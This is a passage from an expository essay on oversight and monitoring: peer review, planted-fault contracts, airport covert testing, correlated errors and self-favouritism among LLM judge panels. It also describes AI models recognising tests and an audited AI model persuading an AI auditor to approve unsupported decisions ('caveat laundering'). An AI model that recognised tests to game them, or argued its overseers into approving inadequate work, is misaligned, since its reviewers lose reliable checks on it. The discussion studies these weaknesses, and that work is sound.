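Hiding authors' names is the obvious remedy for bias towards famous authors. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a 2017 computer science conference, where each paper had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Reviewers who saw a famous name had 1.63 times the odds of recommending acceptance. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed that this kind of statistical test can find bias where none exists, but the finance experiment also suggests that reviewers favour famous authors. Hiding names works less well when authors have already posted the paper online, and it doesn't help when reviewers would accept a faulty method from anyone.

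A more ambitious remedy is the registered report. The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the authors follow the plan. Reviewers then cannot favour a welcome result, and authors have much less to gain from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want.

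Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers may choose because they doubt the original, but even among the new studies only about half supported the first hypothesis. Researchers may also use registered reports to test riskier ideas. Even so, psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, especially with small samples, so much of the gap probably comes from unpublished failures and flexible analysis.

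Registered reports let reviewers correct a bad method before anyone has spent money on it, but only if they recognise it as bad. Reviewers who thought that 200 people were enough to link a gene to depression would have approved a study of that size. Somebody must also compare the finished paper with the approved plan. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) quotes a study of preregistered research, where researchers file a plan but journals need not review it. More than half of the preregistered studies left out planned hypotheses, and more than half added new ones.

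### Open data, replication and traded favours

Open data lets people outside the review process look for faults. In 2012 a paper reported that people were more honest about their car's mileage if they signed an insurance form at the top instead of the bottom. The data became public in 2020. The next year Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, with the help of anonymous researchers, showed that someone had fabricated them. The distances driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped, which never happens with real driving. The journal retracted the paper. A simple chart revealed the problem, but the original reviewers had no data to plot. As with Madoff's share records, though, access to the data helps only if somebody checks them.

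Replication is science's version of a back-check. It can expose errors that every reviewer shares because it does not depend on their opinion of the paper, but a replication that copies the original study too closely can repeat its mistakes. Much larger samples settled the question about depression genes, for example, where another few hundred people would not have.

Some reviewers have a more obvious conflict of interest. At large conferences, reviewers can bid for papers they want to review. In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman described how groups of authors had used this system to get assigned one another's papers and recommend them. NeurIPS now punishes collusion by rejecting all of the colluders' papers, telling their employers and sharing their names with other conferences.

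Random assignment can make such deals harder to carry out. Steven Jecmen and colleagues (2020) designed a method that limits the chance of any reviewer getting a particular paper. In a test on data from a real conference, a 50% limit kept more than 90% of the best possible match between papers and expertise. Nobody knows how much collusion either approach prevents, because successful collusion goes undetected.

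### AI reviews in 2025 and 2026

Conferences have tried several ways of using AI in peer review. The most cautious was a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI conference, where a model commented on reviewers' drafts. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of the reviewers revised their drafts. Their reviews became 80 words longer, and readers judged them more informative.

In 2026 ICML tested the effect of letting reviewers use AI. It banned some reviewers from using it and let others use a language model to understand the paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper. Dudík describes a comparison of 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each rule. The average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, and reviews under the looser rule were about 200 characters longer.

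This trial is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI, because many reviewers ignored the rules. A detector classed 48% of the reviews under the ban as written by humans, compared with 35% under the looser rule, so the ban changed perhaps one review in eight. Even if using AI moved scores by half a point, the groups' average scores would have differed by only about 0.06, which the trial could easily have missed. The trial also did not measure whether reviewers agreed more or found more errors.

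In one comparison, committee members rated reviews of papers under the looser rule slightly higher, and length explained about half of the difference. The ratings were not higher in the comparison between reviewers of the same paper. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding information, so such ratings are a doubtful measure of quality.

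The best evidence on agreement comes from ICLR 2026, where a detector classed 21% of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also had AI systems built on two different models review 60 of the papers. The AI reviews of a given paper resembled each other more than the human reviews did. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores, and were much higher on average. The systems also reused phrases across papers, and one used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of them.

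The AI reviewers' agreement could reflect a shared blind spot or a better standard, and Baumann and colleagues offer two reasons to suspect a blind spot. When a language model rewrote the papers without adding scientific content, the AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Across 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores also better predicted which papers the conference accepted. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time.

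The second reason is weaker than it looks because humans made those decisions after reading the human reviews, so the human scores partly caused the outcome they were used to predict. Papers also tended to have more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores removes more noise. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that the decisions were a poor measure of quality anyway. The rewriting test does not have these problems, although clearer writing can deserve a slightly higher score.

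AI reviewers might also favour papers that AI helped to write. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for this bias in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* They found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that more of the AI-assisted papers were weak, which made the reviews appear to favour AI-assisted papers.

AI reviewers find many errors. To test the system that reviewed every paper at AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in copies of published papers, one at a time. The system found 64% of them, while a model with a single simple instruction found 43%. The system did best on technical correctness (76%) and worst on claims about a paper's significance (45%). People who answered the conference's survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones for spotting technical errors, but thought the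 AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

That 64% isn't directly comparable with the third that medical reviewers found. The *BMJ*'s reviewers each had to find nine major errors in one paper, in a different field, and nobody gave the AAAI papers to human reviewers. One model planted the errors in the AAAI papers and another decided whether each review had found them, so the test may be missing errors that models tend not to think of. A small experiment that Dudík cites used both human and AI reviewers. Only one of 79 human reviews noticed a flaw planted in a conference paper, whereas GPT-4 could identify certain flaws.

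In 2026 NeurIPS set up another trial, in which reviewers work without AI on some papers and with it on others, using it either freely or with structured guidance. Assigning each paper in this trial to two committees would show whether AI help makes reviewers agree more, and planting errors in some papers would show whether it also makes reviewers right more often.

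## Testing the monitor with planted errors

Researchers planted errors in manuscripts to find out how much reviewers noticed. An employer can also plant errors and pay a checker only for reporting them correctly, which gives the checker a reason to look. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) introduces the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Ann is too busy to count the money, so she has to trust Bob's report.

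If Ann pays Bob a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for every mismatch, he can report one every night without opening the till. A bonus for finding no mismatch also fails, because he can report that all is well without counting.

Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports no mismatch. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

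In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor, and answered that the monitor should own the business. Rahman objects that if only the owner can see whether the staff worked, the owner can save on wages by claiming they did not.

### The contract in numbers

Rahman's main example has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Before each shift, the principal tells Friday either to work, with probability 0.9, or to shirk, with probability 0.1. Shirking on request is the planted fault. Robinson does not know which instruction Friday received. He can find out by watching Friday, but the effort is as bad for him as losing 1 unit of pay.

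If Friday had orders to work and Robinson reports that he worked, Robinson earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If Friday had orders to shirk and Robinson reports that he shirked, Robinson earns 1/0.1, or 10. A wrong report earns him nothing.

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Value of effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports what he sees | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always reports work without checking | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
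| Always reports shirking without checking | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Checking and guessing are worth the same, so any increase in pay makes checking the better choice. If both payments rise by 10%, checking is worth 2.2 and guessing 2.1.

The unequal payments keep the contract affordable. If Robinson earned the same amount w for every correct report, he could report "work" every time without checking and be right on 90% of shifts. Checking would be better only if w > 0.9w + 1, so he would have to earn more than 10 per shift, instead of an average of just over 2.

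The principal wants to plant as few faults as possible, because Friday gets nothing done while he shirks. But the rarer the faults are, the more the principal must pay Robinson for catching one.

| Chance of a planted fault | Pay for correctly reporting work | Pay for correctly reporting shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 1,000 |

Robinson's average pay stays at 2, but the larger payment grows without limit. A principal who can pay at most 50 for one report therefore has to plant a fault on at least one shift in 50. The principal also cannot stop planting faults altogether. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right answer without looking and stop checking. Friday would then have no reason to work.

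To avoid the lost work, Rahman suggests that Friday could do something harmless on request, such as changing the colour of his socks. But Robinson might then look only at the socks.

### How the regress ends

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to two ancient writers. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to set guards over a wife, because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another guard, and eventually nobody is left to guard the last one.

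Hurwicz thought this too pessimistic, since societies enforce many of their rules fairly well. Some rules can be enforced without a guard. For example, spikes can slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. More importantly, some people in authority are honest and have enough power or standing to discourage misconduct below them. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they were rare.

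Rahman's solution requires neither an honest monitor nor a second monitor to watch the first. With planted faults, the principal can penalise any shortcut that changes what the monitor reports. The principal can ignore a shortcut that never changes the reports, whatever the worker does. If Bob weighs the coins instead of counting them and still catches every mismatch, he is still doing his job. He might then find a shortcut for the weighing, and another after that, but Rahman proves that if everyone has a finite number of options, this series ends in a method that still catches faults and that the monitor has no reason to abandon.

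The principal could still cheat. For instance, the principal could avoid paying Robinson by denying that Friday had orders to shirk. Rahman's basic model rules this out by assuming that the instructions are verifiable. In a version with two workers, all payments pass between Robinson and the workers, so the principal has no money at stake and no reason to lie.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) examines what happens if a principal keeps adding monitors instead. Each monitor investigates the one before and can offer to hide any wrongdoing in return for a bribe. To prevent this, the reward for exposing a false accusation must be at least as large as the fine for making one. But a large reward also tempts monitors to invent accusations. Deterring that takes a larger fine, which requires a larger reward for the next monitor. If investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing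 and rewards are capped, nobody in the chain investigates honestly.

Strulovici concludes that ethical behaviour is important for enforcing rules, which is close to Hurwicz's view. But he doubts another of Hurwicz's proposals, a circle in which A, B and C monitor one another. Monitors in a circle have some power over their own monitors, which makes collusion easier.

### Bomb images, dropped wallets and known answers

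Airports in many countries test their security screeners with software that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of some passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these added images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they can screen again.

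Besides affecting incentives, the images give screeners practice. People tend to miss things they almost never see, so seeing fake bombs often may make screeners better at finding real ones.

This score counts only how many planted images a screener catches, so someone who flagged every bag would score 100%. Under Rahman's contract, Robinson cannot succeed by always reporting shirking, because he earns nothing if he reports it when Friday had orders to work. At an airport, the long queues would presumably expose such a screener.

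Police departments test their officers' honesty with planted temptations. Rahman cites the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's account of tests in which internal investigators dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the full amount. Other tests targeted particular people, such as tow-truck drivers suspected of stealing from cars.

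New York later also tested officers' tempers. Undercover officers posing as suspects shouted abuse at patrol officers who had answered a call. Four officers failed in about 90 staged incidents over 12 months, according to City Journal. The tests usually focused on officers thought to have a short temper, so this is a good result unless some of them realised they were being tested.

An example closer to Rahman's contract comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Workers who judge the quality of images sometimes receive an image whose quality the employer already knows. If these known images include both good and bad ones, workers cannot pass by giving the same answer every time.

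### When the secret gets out

Rahman's contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were. When Friday is told to work, he can shirk and tell Robinson about the order. Robinson then reports, without looking, that Friday worked, and both get paid. KPMG similarly benefited from learning in advance which audits the inspectors would examine.

Rahman acknowledges this weakness and offers a variant in which Friday gains nothing by telling Robinson the truth, but the variant does not stop Robinson from paying Friday for the secret.

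Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose varying the monitor's rewards at random so that the person under investigation does not know how large a bribe to offer. Suppose an inspector earns either 100 or 500 for reporting a violation, with equal probability. A bribe of 150 will fail half the time, and a bribe that always works must be at least 500. Ortner and Chassang find that random rewards can help, but whether they are the best choice depends on what each side already knows that the other does not.

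Details of a test can also leak without a bribe. In April 2006, investigators working for the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were using false identity papers to test security at 14 airports. While they were testing the third airport, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, emailed a warning to 388 of its staff. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), TSA told staff in the email that the testers altered the date on a boarding pass and that one of them, a white woman, carried an identity card with a photograph of an Asian woman.

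A senior TSA official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, including four at airports still due for testing. Several senior officials knew about the leak, but none told the inspector general, who had 11 airports left to test. The TSA denied intending to tip anyone off and pointed out that airport police had spread the warning first.

### Planted faults that don't resemble real ones

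Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images, and the screeners found 34% of them unrealistic. Sometimes the software had put a weapon in an impossible position, such as through the heel of a shoe, or somewhere no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed a bag.

Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the 88% detection rate probably overstates the share of real threats the screeners would catch. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the projected images also tend to score well on a separate certification test.

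Undercover tests of whole checkpoints have produced much worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that American screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which investigators posed as passengers carrying mock explosives or banned weapons. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screeners missed a fake explosive taped to his back. In a later round, the failure rate was about 80%, according to an ABC News source quoted by International Airport Review.

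These rates are not directly comparable with the 88%, because the undercover tests took place in a different country, covered body searches as well as X-ray images, and used testers who were trying to exploit weaknesses. But a screener can be very good at finding bombs in X-ray images and still miss one on a person, so the choice of planted faults matters. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, recommended that the TSA base more of its own undercover tests on information about risk.

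Test results also have to reach someone who can fix the problem. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, recent undercover tests found serious weaknesses in TSA screening, but in September 2025 DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. By March 2026 the TSA had still not sent the inspector general its required response.

Choosing planted errors more carefully cannot help with faults that the principal does not know about. If Ann has never heard of counterfeit notes, she will not put any in the till, and Bob can pass all her tests without being able to recognise one.

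### Recognising the test

Rahman's contract also works only if the monitor cannot tell planted faults from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite Chiara Bassetti's observations that screeners recognise some projected images because they look artificial. Screeners could then do well on the test by looking for odd images instead of bombs. Some AI models can also recognise tests, but the evidence concerns models being evaluated, not AI judges.

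A monitor who recognises some of the tests is more expensive to motivate. Suppose Robinson can spot a share q of the planted faults without any effort, and reports work the rest of the time. He then earns 1 + q on average and saves effort worth 1, for a total of 2 + q, which is more than the 2 he would get from checking. To make checking worthwhile again, the principal has to multiply both payments by more than

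1 / (1 − q)

If Robinson recognises half the tests, his payments must more than double. If he recognises nine in ten, they must rise more than tenfold, and if he recognises them all, no payment is large enough.

A monitor who can recognise tests can have a reason to hide real faults. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the mismatch. This cannot happen in Rahman's model when the contract works, because the worker follows instructions and every fault is planted. But suppose Ann takes money on 10% of nights and a waiter steals on 2% of the others. If Bob cannot tell the two apart, he does best to report every mismatch, since about 85% of them will be Ann's. If he can, he earns more by reporting only Ann's.

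## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

If Bob cannot recognise counterfeit notes, a second checker might be able to. Developers use panels of AI judges for the same reason, and usually accept the majority verdict. A panel helps only if its judges don't all miss the same things.

### Why more votes should help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Then

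P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where j runs over every number of correct votes that makes a majority. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% and a majority of 25 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, nine voters do worse still, at 27%.

If all nine voters copied their answers from the same newspaper, however, the majority would be right exactly as often as the newspaper.

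### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

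Each judge was right between 64% and 72% of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would be expected to all err on fewer than one pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time.

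The effective number of votes expresses this overlap as a number of independent judges. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, let v be the variance of that score, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average score of k judges has variance

v · (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

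In Kohli's panel, the correlation between judges (r) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

| Average correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
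| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, confirmed this with 32 models on similar tasks. By the same measure, their panels were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

Kohli's result also held on two other collections of sentences and on a test where judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Using models from different developers did not help much either. The errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

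Treating correlated votes as independent can make a small difference between two AI systems look conclusive. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges compare pairs of answers, so 100 pairs produced 1,000 votes. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, a test that counted every vote separately found a statistically significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not.

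### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimates that panels of people have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as panels of models. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random from the labels for each pair. Real reviewers who trained together may share more mistakes than ten strangers would.

The human majority also defined the correct answer, so when the models consistently read a sentence differently from most people, that counted as a shared error even if both readings were reasonable. Of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, 36 were among the third of pairs that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity cannot explain all the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

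Li and colleagues show that the number of people a panel of AI judges is equivalent to also depends on what the panel is for. Their 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people would. The judges were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by how varied their departures from human opinion were, which is still far below 32.

### Why better vote-counting did not help

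Kohli used the correct answers to give more weight to the more accurate judges, which raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Such methods tend to count agreement as evidence of accuracy, so they can give more weight to judges that share a mistake. Across four tests, the first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one test but made the panel worse on another.

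A voting rule can't select the right answer if none of the judges gave it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2% of the problems, less than half the actual share. A low average correlation between judges therefore doesn't rule out problems that they all get wrong.

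The format of a question also affects whether models make the same mistakes. For each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option from a list. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to notice a wrong solution.

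Panels are still sometimes worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions that was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet was more accurate than any single judge in it. The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, but does not directly predict how often the majority will be right.

### When two judges accept the same false claim

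For two judges, Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for false agreement. If the judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

This is the formula for two bonds defaulting together, extended to allow different risks. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. For the earlier example of judges that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the formula gives:

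| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% |

The share cannot exceed 5%, because the better judge rejects the other 95%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They judged fixed claims about subjects such as geography, short passages and film reviews. To compare the families, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

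With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate, which hid part of the benefit of mixing families. Even without those models, mixing families gave an improvement of at most about one percentage point.

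Mixing model families did so little because about half of the false agreement was the overlap expected by chance, which depends only on the error rates. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing the specific pair than by checking who made the models. On average, disagreement between the two probes exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's mistakes, so a second model helped but missed most of them.

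Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two judges both accept both sentences, they have both accepted a false one. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It cannot catch judges that consistently accept the false sentence and reject the true one.

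### Diversity or accuracy?

Suppose a developer has one judge that accepts 10% of false claims and must choose another. The formula gives these results for four possible choices:

| Second judge | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the first judge | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.4 | 3.1% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Different family, less accurate | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
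| Very different, much less accurate | 15% | 0.1 | 2.6% |

Gorbett and colleagues found that using a judge from a different model family lowered correlation by about 0.1. A fall of that size helps if accuracy stays the same, but it does not make up for a judge that accepts twice as many false claims. A much larger fall could, but a very different judge may also reject many true claims, which the formula ignores. For example, a judge that rejected every claim would never join another judge in accepting a false one.

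Hossain and colleagues found that correlations between leading models and much smaller open ones averaged only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers, this raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of just GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the eleven-judge panel scored 71.3% and the three-judge panel 68.0%. The two panels differed by only seven pairs on the chatbot answers and ten on the safety dataset, so neither result is strong evidence about which panel is better.

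Chen's results favour putting accuracy first. On a hard test, a vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. When the models were about equally accurate, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

Choosing only the most accurate judges is not ideal either. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. The right swaps made the panels' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strongest models had largely duplicated one another. Finding those swaps required knowing the correct answers. A sensible approach would be to start with accurate judges and replace any that make the same mistakes as another judge, as long as a test with known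 answers shows that the panel improves.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also affect how a judge grades other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on public multiple-choice tests. On one test of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, it gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated stronger models by marking them wrong when they correctly answered questions it had missed.

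In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. They measured the similarity of two models by how much their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions agreed beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right and the Qwen model 41%.

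Barring a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism. The evidence is correlational, however, and the judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, which newer models have since outperformed.

A judge from a strong model family may prefer that family's answers because they are better, which can look like favouritism. To separate the two, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared, for instance, the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with the support those answers got from other judges. In all four families tested, judges gave their own family's answers more support than other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%, which suggests but does not prove that familiarity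 is a large part of the cause.

Some earlier findings that judges prefer their own answers may be exaggerated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may accept its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. A fair test checks whether the judge is just as likely to accept a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compared each judge with a panel of outside judges grading the same medical answers, and still found that judges preferred their own. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would not have helped. Removing the scoring rubric did not reduce the bias.

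### Do better models share more mistakes?

In 2025, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern that year among 349 models on another test.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of the chatbot pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of five small open judges correlated at 0.20. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

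Some of this convergence may come from mistakes in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same error. The better the judges are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from the key. Suppose three judges each disagree with the key on 8% of items, and the key is wrong on 3%. Their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.36 even if their real mistakes were independent. If the key were wrong on 4.6% of items, the correlation would reach the full 0.56.

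Hossain and colleagues tested whether wrong labels could explain the correlation between judges' errors. They reversed up to 10% of the labels for their ten open judges, and the correlation barely changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels mattered much less than they would for more accurate judges. In a different task, estimating unknown quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key. Removing those items changed the shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not its main cause.

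The evidence that models share many mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that the best models share the most mistakes. A developer can measure the overlap in its own panel with fairly few items, since Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300. For very accurate judges, people would need to check the answer key carefully first.

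## Experiments with AI models as auditors and teams

The judges in those panels gave their verdicts and received no reply. A human auditor, by contrast, spends months talking to the company under audit, which gives the company many chances to win the auditor over. Researchers have begun to put AI models in similar positions, as auditors who hear from the party they audit, as members of teams, and as companies in a simulated market.

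### When the audited model can reply

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment with 150 cases. The cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's performance and weaknesses. In each case, one AI model had made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy. A second model, the auditor, gave a first verdict. In most cases the audited model then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

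In one example, the audited model proposed certifying another model for release. That model's overall score was above the launch threshold, but it did badly on support for small businesses. Under the policy, such a weakness counted against the model unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved plan for dealing with it. The auditor correctly objected that the file didn't show whether the developer had done either. The audited model acknowledged that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that certifying with a disclosure was reasonable and that later tests could address the weakness. After replies like this, about one auditor in eight switched its verdict to approval. The essay calls this "caveat laundering", because a missing requirement is restated as a caveat, which is then treated as permission.

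When the audited model did not reply, the auditor wrongly approved 0 of 25 cases. When the audited model replied without new evidence, the auditor dropped its objection and approved about 12% of the time. This rate fell to 4% when the auditor's instructions included a reminder to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence. The remaining failures were all in model-card cases, mostly where the audited model could read the auditor's full reasoning and tailor its reply to the open question.

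The result looks like the unconscious bias of human auditors, although this auditor was not being paid. But the experiment is small and the write-up informal. If the auditor wrongly approved 12% of cases with or without a reply, it would have only about a 4% chance of making no mistakes in 25 cases, so the reply probably did matter. The reminder's effect is less certain, because the essay does not say how many cases the failure rates of 12% without the reminder and 4% with it are based on. With 125 cases in each condition, the reminder cut the failures from 15 to five, which would rarely happen by chance, but with 25 it cut them from three to one, which could easily be chance.

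The author also made every case borderline, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary audit would go wrong. Some of the approvals may have been defensible. In the model-card example, the policy excused weaknesses that were disclosed, and a promise to disclose this one came close to meeting that requirement.

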